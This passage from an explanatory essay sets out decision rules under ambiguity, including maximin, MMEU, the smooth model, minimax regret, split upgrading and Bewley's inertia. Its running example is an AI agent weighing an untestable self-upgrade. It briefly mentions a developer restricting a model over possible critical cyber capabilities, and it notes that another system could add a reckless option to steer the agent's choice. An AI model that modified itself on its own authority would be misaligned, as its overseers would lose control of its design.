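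Suppose that an upgrade can go in three ways, and that one design has utilities (−90, −90, 10) and a second has (10, 10, −90). In each design the first two possibilities have equal utility, so the agent can merge them, which leaves (−90, 10) and (10, −90). These differ only in which possibility has which utility, so the agent must be indifferent between them, and therefore between the original designs, even though the first fails in two ways out of three and the second in only one. Any design with a worst outcome of −90, a best outcome of 10 and a third outcome between them is no worse than the first design and no better than the second, so it must be as good as both, and only the best and worst outcomes can matter.

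The condition about merging is attractive because, under the principle of indifference, an agent's estimate of p depended on how it counted its components. Hurwicz's conditions rule that out, but they have a serious drawback. The agent cannot prefer (−90, 10, 10) to (−90, −90, 10), although the first is better in one possibility and worse in none. If we also require this preference, the conditions contradict one another. It seems better to conclude that an agent is hardly ever so ignorant that it should ignore everything between the extremes.

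Another compromise, which the encyclopedia traces to Hodges and Lehmann in 1952, combines the worst case with the agent's best estimate. If that estimate is 0.076, the failure rate in the pool of 400 small edits and 100 redesigns, upgrading has an expected utility of +2.4. The agent weights this value by c, its confidence in the estimate, and weights the lowest expected utility, −20, by 1 − c. Upgrading then scores 2.4c − 20(1 − c), so the agent accepts only if c is above about 0.89.

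### The smooth model

An agent may think that some failure rates in its range are more plausible than others without being willing to act on their average. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule for such agents. The agent gives each probability function P a weight μ(P), calculates the expected utility of the option under P, transforms the result with an increasing function φ, and averages:

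V(a) = Σ μ(P) × φ(EU_P(a)).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility with the averaged probability. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as expected utility rises, a drop in expected utility counts against an option more than an equal rise counts in its favour, which makes the agent averse to ambiguity.

Suppose the weights follow the pool of past cases, with 0.8 on a failure probability of 0.02 and 0.2 on a failure probability of 0.30. The expected utility of upgrading is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−20) = +2.4, so an agent that maximizes expected utility upgrades. Now let φ(x) = −exp(−x/10).

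| Failure probability | Weight | Expected utility x | φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | +8 | −0.449 |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | −20 | −7.389 |

The weighted average of φ(x) is about −1.837. Keeping has an expected utility of 0 for certain, and φ(0) = −1, which is higher, so the agent refuses the upgrade. Its *certainty equivalent* for the upgrade, the sure utility it considers equally good, is the x that solves −exp(−x/10) = −1.837, or about −6.1. The agent would accept a sure loss of 6 units of utility rather than install a design whose expected utility it calculates as +2.4.

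If thousands of comparable upgrades had established a failure rate of exactly 0.076, the same agent would accept, because it would have only one expected utility to transform, and φ(2.4) is higher than φ(0). The model therefore avoids one part of the problem of false precision, that a maximizer weights a guess and a measured frequency equally. Klibanoff and colleagues explain that someone may put the chance that a particular expert is right at 20 percent, know that this guess is much less informed than the odds of a lottery, and want to act more cautiously on it.

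How cautious the agent is depends on the curvature of φ. With φ(x) = −exp(−αx), the certainty equivalent is about +1.7 when α is 0.01, −6.1 when α is 0.1 (as above), and −18.4 when α is 1. As α grows, the certainty equivalent approaches −20, the MMEU value. The agent rejects this upgrade when α exceeds about 0.033.

Klibanoff and colleagues consider the smooth model's main advantage to be that it separates belief from attitude. If one MMEU agent refuses an upgrade that another accepts, the first may have different information or be more averse to ambiguity, and the credal set that represents its choices does not show which. In the smooth model, the weights represent the agent's information and φ represents its attitude to ambiguity. In *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (2010), Epstein uses two Ellsberg-style thought experiments to argue that the model's axioms are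 problematic and do not support this separation. Klibanoff and colleagues replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012) that the model handles both experiments naturally.

A more immediate problem for an unverifiable upgrade is that the agent needs weights that the smooth model does not supply. In one respect, a cautious φ makes the decision more sensitive to those weights. A maximizer accepts if the weight on 0.30 is below 0.286, but the agent with α = 0.1 accepts only if it is below about 0.08. With so little evidence, distinguishing 5 percent from 10 percent is harder than distinguishing 10 percent from 50.

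### When keeping may also go wrong

So far, keeping the present design has had a guaranteed value of 0, which gives every cautious rule a safe option. But the present design may have faults too. Suppose the agent finds signs of a latent defect in its approval layer. The probability r that the defect is real and will cause a failure could be anything from 0 to 0.40, and the failure would mean a loss of 90. The upgrade would repair the defect, and its own prospects are the same as before.

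Keeping the current system now has an expected utility of −90r, which can be as low as −36. The expected utility of upgrading can be as low as −20. An agent using MMEU therefore installs the upgrade it previously refused, and does so whenever the upper bound on r exceeds 20/90, or about 0.22.

| Rule | Value of upgrading | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | −90 | −90 |
| MMEU | −20 | −36 |
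| Hurwicz, weight w on the lowest expected utility | 8 − 28w | −36w |
| Smooth model, α = 0.1 | −6.1 | −15.2 |

Maximin ranks the options equally, because the worst outcome of both is −90. Under Hurwicz's rule the agent upgrades at every weight, since 8 − 28w is always greater than −36w. The last row uses a weight of 0.9 on r = 0 and 0.1 on r = 0.40. A weight of about 0.024 on r = 0.40 would be enough to make that agent upgrade.

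Ambiguity aversion is different from attachment to the present design. An ambiguity-averse agent stays as it is when it knows its own design better than the replacement, as it often will, because it has a record of its own past behaviour. But a latent defect may leave no trace in that record, and a defect in the approval layer might also prevent the agent from noticing signs of that defect.

The reversal is uncomfortable because the agent's evidence still allows the present design to be perfectly sound and the upgrade to fail 30 percent of the time, in which case upgrading loses 20 units on average. MMEU takes the worst case of each option separately, so its ranking depends on how suspiciously the agent has examined each one. If the agent lists many ways its present design might fail, but only a few for a design it has never run, this cautious rule will favour the unfamiliar design.

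### Harsanyi's objection

The best-known attack on worst-case reasoning is Harsanyi's (1975) *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, which argues that nobody should use maximin for any decision. It was a reply to John Rawls's work on justice, which had argued that people would use maximin to choose the basic institutions of their society if they did not know what position they would have in it.

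Harsanyi's example is a person in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it means flying there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, so maximin requires the person to stay, however small the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody should cross a street. Harsanyi traces the absurdity to a failure of continuity, and says it is irrational to let a possible misfortune determine everything one does, however unlikely one thinks it is.

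This criticism of maximin seems right for self-upgrades. Almost any change to a complicated system could conceivably end in disaster, including changes whose failure rate the agent can estimate quite well. An agent that applied maximin to every change could hardly change anything unless its present design exposed it to equally bad disasters.

Harsanyi attacked maximin more broadly than Wald had defended it. In a passage that Gilboa and Schmeidler quote, Wald called such a solution reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. People do know roughly how often planes crash, and MMEU takes that knowledge into account. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 10, death is worth −1,000,000, and the records show a risk of death below one in a million. The lowest expected utility of flying is then about 9, so an MMEU agent takes the plane.

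Harsanyi's complaint still applies, in a weaker form, when the evidence leaves a wide range. Suppose an agent's range for the failure rate is 0.02 to 0.08. Its lowest expected utility for upgrading is +2, so it accepts. Then it comes across a far-fetched comparison with a group of redesigns that failed 30 percent of the time. If it adds 0.30 to the set, the lowest expected utility drops to −20, and if it does not, the comparison has no effect. The smooth model can give a barely credible rate a small weight, which a credal set cannot do, and this is a good reason to prefer the smooth model when the agent has some basis for the weights. If an agent with α = 0.1 was certain of a failure rate of 0.02 and then moved 1 percent of its weight to 0.30, its certainty equivalent would fall only from 8 to about 6.6.

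Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but argued that it does so only when its choice has close to the highest expected utility. Where the two rules differ substantially, he thought closer inspection always favours expected utility. His argument is convincing for plane crashes but not very convincing in the running example, where someone who inspects the evidence closely finds some values of p that support one answer and some that support the other. A critic who calls refusing unreasonable because its expected utility is lower would first have to show that p is below 0.10.

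### Caution about odds and caution about outcomes

Soares instead objects that MMEU does not even make an agent cautious. The rule guards against unfavourable odds, but once those odds are fixed, the agent gambles as freely as one that maximises expected utility. He describes a game in which an MMEU agent turns down a small certain win for a bet with a 99% chance of losing $1,000, because the bet has the higher expected value in the less favourable of two situations.

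The same thing happens with upgrades. Suppose one upgrade has a measured failure rate of 0.08 and another has a failure rate that could be anything from 0.001 to 0.12. Each gains 10 units if it works and loses 90 if it fails. Their values under MMEU are +2 and −2, so the agent installs the first and refuses the second. Yet the first loses 90 units in 8 cases out of 100, and the second may fail only one-eightieth as often. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will never lose 90 units, even if avoiding that loss is its main concern.

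Soares thinks caution should be expressed in the utilities. If a failed upgrade would be a catastrophe, L should be large, and a maximizer with a large L already avoids all but the safest upgrades. In the post where he first set out the case for MMEU, written as So8res, he regards ambiguity aversion as a bias but allows that it might help people who tend to be overconfident.

Defenders can accept most of this. MMEU protects an agent against mistakes about probabilities, and an agent that also needs protection against a particular outcome can give that outcome a very low utility. But no choice of G and L can make a maximizer treat a guessed failure rate of 0.076 differently from a measured one in a single, final choice between upgrading and keeping. The two sides disagree about whether it should treat them differently. The case for extra caution is strongest when an upgrade is irreversible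 and the agent cannot test it, and so cannot follow Soares's advice to look for more evidence. Even then the case is not conclusive, because an agent that always refuses such upgrades may miss a large total gain from those that would have worked.

### What to leave in the set

In the running example, MMEU's recommendation depends only on the upper end of the range, which the agent took from a record of 100 redesigns, 30 of which failed. A true failure rate of 0.35 could easily produce that record, and raising the upper end to 0.35 would lower the value of upgrading to −25. If the agent instead decided that the redesigns were not comparable to its new algorithm and lowered the upper end to 0.09, the value would be +1 and it would upgrade. A maximizer has the same problem, because its decision depended on a weight it could not justify. But MMEU requires only a bound, which is sometimes easier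 to defend than an estimate.

MMEU's answer also depends on how the agent describes its uncertainty. The new algorithm already exists, so whether it contains a fatal flaw may already be settled, even though the agent doesn't know the answer. The agent could then say that the right probability of failure is either 0 or 1. Its credal set would include 1, its lowest expected utility would be −90, and MMEU would give the same answer as maximin. Soares raises this problem with a tennis match that is already over. If the credence in either player's victory must be 0 or 1, an MMEU agent refuses to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one. To avoid this, an agent has to use failure rates for kinds of upgrade instead of the truth about this one, and someone has to choose which kinds to use.

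These difficulties have led some theorists to accept much of the criticism without returning to expected utility. The economist Klaus Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein, two critics of the field, that the literature on ambiguity aversion has not explained Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to ambiguity. He proposes that a rational agent should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity, and argues that robust choices legitimately depend on context, even when this violates the usual standards of consistency.

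Organizations also have to decide when a possibility is remote enough to ignore. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the critical level of cybersecurity capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level under the company's safety framework if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not classified Astra as critical. It still paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated testing environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

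This was a developer's decision about a model, not an agent's decision about itself. It resembles MMEU in that the company acted on a possibility its evidence left open, without publishing a probability for it. No test reduces the chance of a dangerous capability to exactly zero, so "cannot rule out" must have meant more than that the chance was above zero. OpenAI tied the phrase to strong performance in its preliminary evaluations, so it must have used some standard, perhaps an informal one, for which possibilities to take seriously.

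A maximizer might well have done the same. If a precaution sacrifices 1 unit of value and would prevent a loss of 90, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 1/90, or about 1.1 percent. The company also kept the model, which maximin might have required it to give up. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the company was working to make Astra generally available.

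## Minimax regret and partial upgrading

A worst-case test considers how badly an upgrade could go. But an agent that keeps its present design can also lose something, namely the gain it would have had from an upgrade that worked. An agent that uses *minimax regret* counts both losses. The *regret* of an option in a given state of the world is the utility of the best available option in that state minus the utility of the option itself:

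R(a, s) = max over b of U(b, s) − U(a, s).

The agent finds the largest regret of each option and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) credits the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1951. An agent can apply it to outcomes or to expected utilities.

### Regret over outcomes

| | Regret if the design works | Regret if the design fails | Largest regret |
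|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Keep | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the running example, the agent keeps its present design. In general, upgrading risks a regret of L and keeping risks a regret of G, so the agent upgrades only if L is smaller than G. This comparison doesn't depend on the failure probability p. The agent makes the same choice as an expected-utility maximizer that considers success and failure equally likely.

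Both rules ignore p, but maximin also ignores G, whereas an agent using minimax regret would accept the upgrade if success had a utility of ten million. The rules also differ when the agent faces replacement and keeping its current design has a utility of −50. Keeping then has a regret of 60 if the new design works, while upgrading has a regret of only 40 if it fails, so an agent using minimax regret upgrades. Under minimax regret, Harsanyi's traveller would still refuse to fly to Chicago, because the regret of missing a job worth 10 is much smaller than the regret of a death worth −1,000,000. Harsanyi's objection to maximin therefore applies to this version of minimax regret whenever the possible loss is larger than the possible gain.

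An agent using minimax regret may also give up some utility to gain information. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities*, describe a robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake has broken, which the client will tolerate, or ten have, which the client won't. Carrying on has a utility of 10,000 in the first case and −10,000 in the second, and going back for new cupcakes has a utility of 0. The robot can also open the box and count before deciding, which lowers its utility by 4,999. Counting has a regret of 4,999 in both cases, while the other two options each have a maximum regret of 10,000, so the robot counts. Under maximin it would go back without counting.

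Similarly, suppose a perfect test of the new learning algorithm existed, but running it reduced the agent's payoff by 4. Testing would yield 6 if the algorithm works and −4 if it doesn't. The regret is 4 either way, so the agent would test. An agent using maximin wouldn't run the test if it reduced the payoff at all, because it can get 0 for certain by keeping its present design.

Bonanno treats regret as a feeling. He points out that most work on regret assumes that the agent later learns which state it was in. In his version, an agent has regret only if it ends up knowing that another option would have been better. An agent that keeps its design usually never finds out whether the new one would have worked, so keeping carries no regret, and the agent refuses every upgrade that might fail and leave it worse off. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*,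 instead uses regret to measure how far a choice falls short of the best one. This second reading suits self-upgrades better, because an agent that forgoes a gain is worse off whether or not it finds out.

### Regret over a range of probabilities

The second version of the rule uses what the agent knows about p. For each failure probability in its range, the agent compares the expected utility of an option with that of the better option at that probability. Since D(p) = G − p(G + L), which is the same as (G + L)(p* − p), the regrets are easy to find. When p is above p*, keeping is better, and upgrading has a regret of (G + L)(p − p*). This is largest at the top of the range, p_high. When p is below p*, upgrading is better, and keeping has a regret of (G + L)(p* − p), which is largest at the bottom, p_low. The agent therefore upgrades when

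p_high − p* < p* − p_low,

which is the same as

(p_low + p_high)/2 < p*.

Under minimax regret, the agent upgrades exactly when the midpoint of the range is below the break-even probability. In the running example, the largest regret is 100 × 0.20 = 20 for upgrading and 100 × 0.08 = 8 for keeping the present design. The midpoint is 0.16, which is above 0.10, so the agent keeps its present design. It does the same under MMEU, but minimax regret is less strict. With the lower end at 0.02, the agent accepts the upgrade under minimax regret if the upper end is below 0.18, while under MMEU the upper end must be below 0.10.

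A maximizer that applies the principle of indifference to the failure rates also acts on the midpoint, but its answer depends on how it describes the range. An agent using minimax regret avoids this problem because redescribing the range doesn't change the expected utilities at its two ends. But the agent has to justify both ends of the range, not only the upper one.

Halpern and Leung use a slightly different measure. They calculate an option's regret in each outcome, average those regrets using p, and take the largest average over the range of p. Upgrading has an average regret of 90p, which is at most 27, and keeping has an average regret of 10(1 − p), which is at most 9.8, so the agent still keeps its design.

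The two measures can disagree. An MMEU agent refused the upgrade with a failure rate between 0.001 and 0.12. The midpoint of that range is about 0.06, so an agent using the midpoint rule accepts. On Halpern and Leung's measure, the largest average regret is 10.8 for upgrading and 9.99 for keeping the current version, so the agent refuses. Their measure compares the agent with one that knows whether the design will fail, while the midpoint rule compares it with one that knows only the failure rate. Perfect foresight seems a harsh standard if failure depends on chance events after installation. It is more reasonable if the flaw is already in the code, where a sufficiently good inspection could find it.

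Halpern and Leung's own proposal adds weights. The best-supported probability has a weight of 1, and the agent multiplies the average regret under each of the others by a smaller weight before finding the largest. If the agent considers only the failure rates 0.02 and 0.30 and gives the first a weight of 1, it upgrades when the weight on the second is below about 0.36. A far-fetched comparison with a bad group of redesigns would no longer decide the matter by itself, but the agent again needs weights that its evidence may not supply.

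### Upgrading some of the copies

So far the agent has had to choose one option outright. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) considers a planner who can give an existing treatment to some people and a new one to others. He finds that the minimax-regret choice is a mixture whenever the planner doesn't know which treatment is better.

An agent that runs as many copies can do the same. Suppose it installs the upgrade in a share x of its copies, and measure utility per copy across the whole group. At failure probability p, the expected utility of doing so is xD(p). If upgrading is better, the agent regrets the copies it left alone, and its largest regret is 8(1 − x). If keeping is better, it regrets the copies it upgraded, and its largest regret is 20x. One of these falls as x rises and the other grows, so the larger of the two is smallest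 where they are equal:

8(1 − x) = 20x, so x = 8/28 ≈ 0.286.

The general formula is

x = (p* − p_low)/(p_high − p_low).

The agent upgrades two of every seven copies, which reduces its largest regret from 8 to about 5.7. If it had no information about p, the range would run from 0 to 1 and the share of copies it upgrades would equal p*, or 0.10. Its largest regret would then fall only from 10 to 9.

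In the running example, only minimax regret leads to a split. A maximizer upgrades every copy or none, depending on whether it puts p above or below 0.10, and under MMEU the agent upgrades none. Under minimax regret, the agent treats all its copies alike only when the whole range lies on one side of p*. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives the corresponding result for medical treatments. If the agent has to treat every copy alike, it chooses the option that would have had the larger share in a split, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) shows for a planner who may not divide a population. This is the same as the midpoint rule, since x is above one half exactly when the midpoint is below p*.

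*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) gives a formula that also applies when the value of the present design is uncertain. The share of copies to upgrade is the largest regret of keeping the present design, divided by the sum of the largest regrets of keeping and upgrading. With the latent defect described earlier, keeping could have an expected utility anywhere from −36 to 0, and upgrading anywhere from −20 to +8. If every combination is possible, the largest regret is 44 for keeping and 20 for upgrading, so the agent would upgrade 44/64, or about 69 percent, of its copies.

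Manski illustrates the appeal of splitting with an invented disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. Only one of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves the whole population or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the population, it saves exactly half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. Everyone on the wrong treatment dies together, so the case for splitting doesn't depend on failures being independent. It therefore also applies to copies that share a design flaw.

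A split also produces evidence, and Manski proposes that a planner recalculate the share as results come in. In his example, a school district knows that pupils complete 2.7 grades of high school on average in the four years after middle school. It doesn't know how a new preparatory programme will affect this, so the average under the programme could be anything from 0 to 4. The district starts by enrolling 32.5 percent of pupils. As the first group moves through high school, the possible range narrows, and the share rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent. Similarly, if the first upgraded copies narrowed the agent's range to between 0.02 and 0.14, the agent would raise its share to two thirds. An agent that always keeps its present design gets no such evidence. Manski's *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* identifies the same problem in institutions that habitually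 defer to existing policy. The copies provide less evidence if a failure takes years to appear, as corrupted learning might.

Manski (2009), in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, extends the result to a large class of problems in which welfare isn't a simple sum, so it doesn't depend on adding up utility across copies. When the data are noisy, however, it depends on how the planner penalizes regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that a planner who minimizes the largest average squared regret always splits, however narrow the range. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that in a class of such problems many different plans minimize the largest ordinary regret, so the rule doesn't always determine which plan to choose.

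### When splitting does not help

Manski's result assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. He gives climate policy as a case where this assumption fails, because a government can set different emissions rules for different firms but cannot confine the warming to the firms that cause it.

Copies of an AI system may well be in the same position, since they might share memory or credentials, or act in each other's name. Suppose that if the design is flawed, even one upgraded copy does as much damage as a full upgrade, a loss of 90 per copy across the whole group. Upgrading a share x then has an expected utility of 10x(1 − p) − 90p. This increases with x, so if the agent upgrades any copies, it does best to upgrade them all. At p = 0.30, upgrading two in seven would have an expected utility of −25, and so a regret of 25, compared with 20 for a full upgrade. The agent again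 has to choose between upgrading every copy and upgrading none, and it keeps its present design.

An agent with only one copy also cannot split, just as a single x-pox patient cannot take half of each treatment. If it can run both algorithms side by side without either contaminating the other, it might use the new one for two tasks in seven. Otherwise it can hold a lottery that selects the upgrade with probability 2/7. Before the draw, the lottery has the same expected utility at every p as upgrading two copies in seven, so its largest regret is also 5.7.

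After the draw, though, the agent has either upgraded completely or not at all. If it draws "upgrade", it faces a possible regret of 20, and it would refuse if it applied the midpoint rule then. It therefore has to bind itself to the result in advance. Even then, the lottery protects it less than the figure of 5.7 suggests, because that figure averages over draws that did not happen. A group of seven separate copies limits its loss by upgrading only two, but a single agent that draws "upgrade" and then suffers a failure loses the full 90. The low average seems a weak reason to gamble on an irreversible upgrade to the only copy.

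### Menu dependence

An agent's regret depends on the best option available, so adding an option can change what the agent chooses, even if it does not choose the new option. Suppose design A works if the agent's surroundings stay the same and fails if they change, and design C is meant for when they change.

| | A works | A fails | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
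| Keep | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| A | +10 | −8 | 8 | 20 |
| C | −5 | +12 | – | 15 |

With only the first two options, the agent installs A. Once C is available, the best it could do if A fails rises from 0 to 12. The largest regret from installing A rises to 20, while the largest regret from keeping the present design rises only to 12, so the agent keeps its present design. Adding C has changed its decision about A, even though it rejects C. Decision theorists call the set of available options the *menu* and say that such choices violate the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

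Keeping the present design is also odd because an expected-utility maximizer would not do so at any probability that A fails. A has the highest expected utility if that probability is below 3/7, and C does if it is above 3/7. At 3/7, both are worth about +2.3, which is still better than keeping. A lottery with a 3/7 chance of A and a 4/7 chance of C is better than keeping in both states, with an expected utility of about +1.4 if A works and +3.4 if it fails. A minimax-regret agent that may use lotteries would choose this one. Its choices still depend on the menu, because it would give keeping a 4/9 chance if C were unavailable and no chance when C is available.

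Adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every state doesn't change the regret of the other options, so a botched copy of an upgrade, which changed the choice under maximin safety, has no effect here. Someone who wants to steer the agent has to add an option that beats all the existing ones in at least one state. In the running example, suppose they add a reckless upgrade that is worth 200 if the new approach works and −2,000 if it fails. The largest regret is then 200 for not upgrading, 190 for the original upgrade and 2,000 for the reckless one. The agent now installs the original upgrade, which it had refused, although it has learned nothing new about how likely that upgrade is to fail. It makes the same choice if regret is calculated over failure probabilities from 0.02 to 0.30, because the largest regrets are then 156, 148 and 460.

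This does not depend on the particular numbers. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if somebody adds a suitable alternative. It also proves that every rule based on regrets violates the independence condition, unless the rule amounts to minimizing expected cost under some fixed probabilities.

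Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe the same dependence in terms of beliefs. An agent that minimizes its largest regret acts like a maximizer with the prior least favourable to it, but that prior depends on the decision problem. When the agent in the running example upgrades two copies in seven, it acts as if p were 0.10, the value at which upgrading and keeping are equally good. If the gain rose to 20, it would act as if p were about 0.18. Its evidence about failure would be the same in both cases, so these values of p cannot be its actual beliefs.

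### Stoye's axioms and the dispute over the menu

The economist Jörg Stoye worked out which conditions on an agent's preferences amount to minimax regret. Gulko and Leung restate one of his lists, for the version without probabilities. The list contains every condition for MMEU except certainty independence, each applied within a single menu. It also requires that the menu not affect how the agent ranks options that have the same value in every state.

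Three further conditions matter more for the comparison with other rules:

- *Symmetry*: exchanging the payoffs of two possibilities throughout the menu leaves the ranking unchanged, so no possibility counts as likelier than another.
- *Independence*: mixing every option on the menu with the same further option, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking unchanged.
- *Independence of never strictly optimal alternatives*: adding an option that is not strictly the best in any state leaves the ranking of the others unchanged.

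Symmetry is a condition for choices made without any information about likelihoods, so an agent with a credal set has to give it up. It is hard to accept in the running example, where the agent knows that the probability of failure is at most 0.30.

The main difference from MMEU is that minimax regret satisfies the independence condition. Mixing both options with a bet on the design being faulty reversed the preference of an agent using MMEU. Under minimax regret, the same mixing halves the regret of upgrading from 20 to 10 and the regret of keeping from 8 to 4, so keeping still has the smaller regret. Minimax regret instead departs from expected utility theory by letting the ranking of options change with the menu, which MMEU does not allow.

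An agent without a single ranking needs a separate instruction for each menu. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives the example of a player, Ida, who minimizes regret and is indifferent among three of her four actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. No ordering of her actions can represent both choices.

Critics regard this as a defect, since it seems that whether A is better than keeping should depend only on those two options. Defenders can reply that an option nobody chooses still shows what was achievable. If C is available, an agent that installs A and fails gives up 12 more units than it would if C were unavailable, and someone who cares about falling short of the best should take this into account. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of the independence condition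 as the way ambiguity shows up in behaviour. This is useful for detecting ambiguity, but it doesn't show that a reasonable agent should respond to it this way.

Manski thinks that axioms help to interpret choices, but that a planner should judge a rule by its results. He defends minimax regret on those grounds, because a choice whose largest regret is small is close to the best one whatever the truth turns out to be. He considers this property desirable, but claims only that it makes the choice reasonable, not optimal.

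That defence is fairly persuasive when circumstances fix the menu, as when a doctor chooses between two approved drugs. It is much less persuasive for self-upgrades. If another system proposes the designs, it can add a reckless one to make a bad one look acceptable. If the agent proposes its own designs, it has no natural place to stop, because each design it imagines can raise the standard for all the others, and a new decision rule would be another design to consider. The agent could limit the menu to designs it has built and could install today, but then its decision about an upgrade would depend on which other designs it happened to have built.

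## Sets of probabilities that leave the choice open

MMEU and minimax regret nearly always select an option, but only because each adds a special concern to the evidence, MMEU for the lowest expected utility and minimax regret for the largest shortfall. An agent without either concern could compare its options under every member of its credal set and form a preference only when all the comparisons agree. In the running example, upgrading is 8 units better than keeping at p = 0.02 but 20 units worse at p = 0.30, so the agent prefers neither.

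This agent is not indifferent, because an indifferent agent would accept the upgrade if the gain rose slightly. If G rose from 10 to 11, then at p = 0.30 upgrading would still be about 19 units worse than keeping, and this agent would still prefer neither. Theorists call such preferences *incomplete*.

### Three ways to rule options out

An agent with incomplete preferences can still reject some options. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed only options that are *E-admissible*, meaning that they have the highest expected utility under at least one member of the credal set. Upgrading is best at p = 0.02 and keeping is best at p = 0.30, so the agent may do either.

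The statistician Peter Walley preferred *maximality*. An option is maximal unless another option has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Neither upgrading nor keeping is better throughout the range, so both are maximal.

Under *interval dominance*, the agent compares only the options' ranges of expected utility. It rejects an option if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest. The expected utility of upgrading ranges from −20 to +8 and that of keeping is always 0, so the agent again rejects neither.

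With two options, E-admissibility and maximality always agree. Unless keeping beats upgrading at every p in the range, upgrading does at least as well as keeping at some p, so it is a best option there. With three options, the two rules can disagree, because an option can do at least as well as each of the others at some probability without doing at least as well as both at the same probability.

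The earlier menu with designs A and C is an example. Keeping is worth 0. If the agent's surroundings stay the same, A is worth +10 and C is worth −5. If they change, A is worth −8 and C is worth +12. Suppose the probability of a change lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Keeping is maximal because neither design beats it at every probability in that range. A has an expected utility of −0.8 at 0.6, and C has an expected utility of −1.6 at 0.2. But keeping is not E-admissible, because at least one design beats it at each probability in the range. A has a positive expected utility below about 0.56, and C has one above about 0.29.

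In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) gives a similar case with bets on a coin and doubts that an option like keeping should count as optimal, because a lottery between the other two beats it at every probability. Here, that lottery selects A with probability 3/7 and C otherwise. If the menu includes all such lotteries, E-admissibility and maximality agree again. The drawback of E-admissibility is that the agent cannot compare options two at a time. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes, the test selects a set of acceptable options directly.

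An MMEU agent would keep its present design here, because that design's minimum expected utility is 0 and those of the new designs are −0.8 and −1.6. It would do so even though, at each probability it considers possible, one or the other of the new designs is better. Troffaes proves that MMEU always selects a maximal option, and his coin example shows that this option need not be E-admissible.

Interval dominance rules out the fewest options. Suppose a more aggressive version of the upgrade in the running example is worth 11 if it works and −150 if it fails. It is worse than the original upgrade at every p from 0.02 to 0.30, so it is not maximal. But its expected utility ranges from about −37 to +7.8, which overlaps with the original's range of −20 to +8, so interval dominance does not exclude it. The test's main attraction is that it is quick to calculate.

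All three tests leave fewer options open as the credal set shrinks, whereas MMEU usually selects a single option even when the agent is completely ignorant. Someone who knows which options an agent that uses one of these tests considers open therefore learns something about how good its evidence is.

### Bewley's status quo rule

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley combined incomplete preferences with a rule of inertia, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every member of its credal set. At p = 0.30, upgrading is worse than keeping the current design, so the agent keeps it. It would upgrade only if the top of the range were below 0.10.

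MMEU and Bewley's rule have the same threshold in the running example, but they differ when the present design may have a latent defect. In that case an agent using MMEU upgrades. An agent using Bewley's rule compares the options under each combination of probabilities, and it keeps its design because in one combination the defect is not real and the upgrade fails 30 percent of the time. Having many suspicions about the present design is therefore no longer enough to make the agent switch to an unfamiliar one, but the agent may also keep a design that is quite likely to fail.

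Bewley's rule depends heavily on what counts as the status quo. Suppose developers install the new algorithm overnight, and the agent can restore the old one without penalty before anything goes wrong. An agent using MMEU restores it. An agent using Bewley's rule does not, because at p = 0.02 restoring the old algorithm would give up 8 units. With the same evidence and goals, it keeps an upgrade that it would have refused to install, so whoever sets the default determines the decision. For an agent that learns continuously, the default may be unclear, since "going on as before" could mean freezing its present parameters or continuing to change them.

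### How a record of successes moves the range

The range from 0.02 to 0.30 came from records of small edits and complete redesigns. An agent without any records might start with every failure probability from 0 to 1. But an agent that is open to every possible prior opinion about the failure rate can never learn, even though starting this way seems modest.

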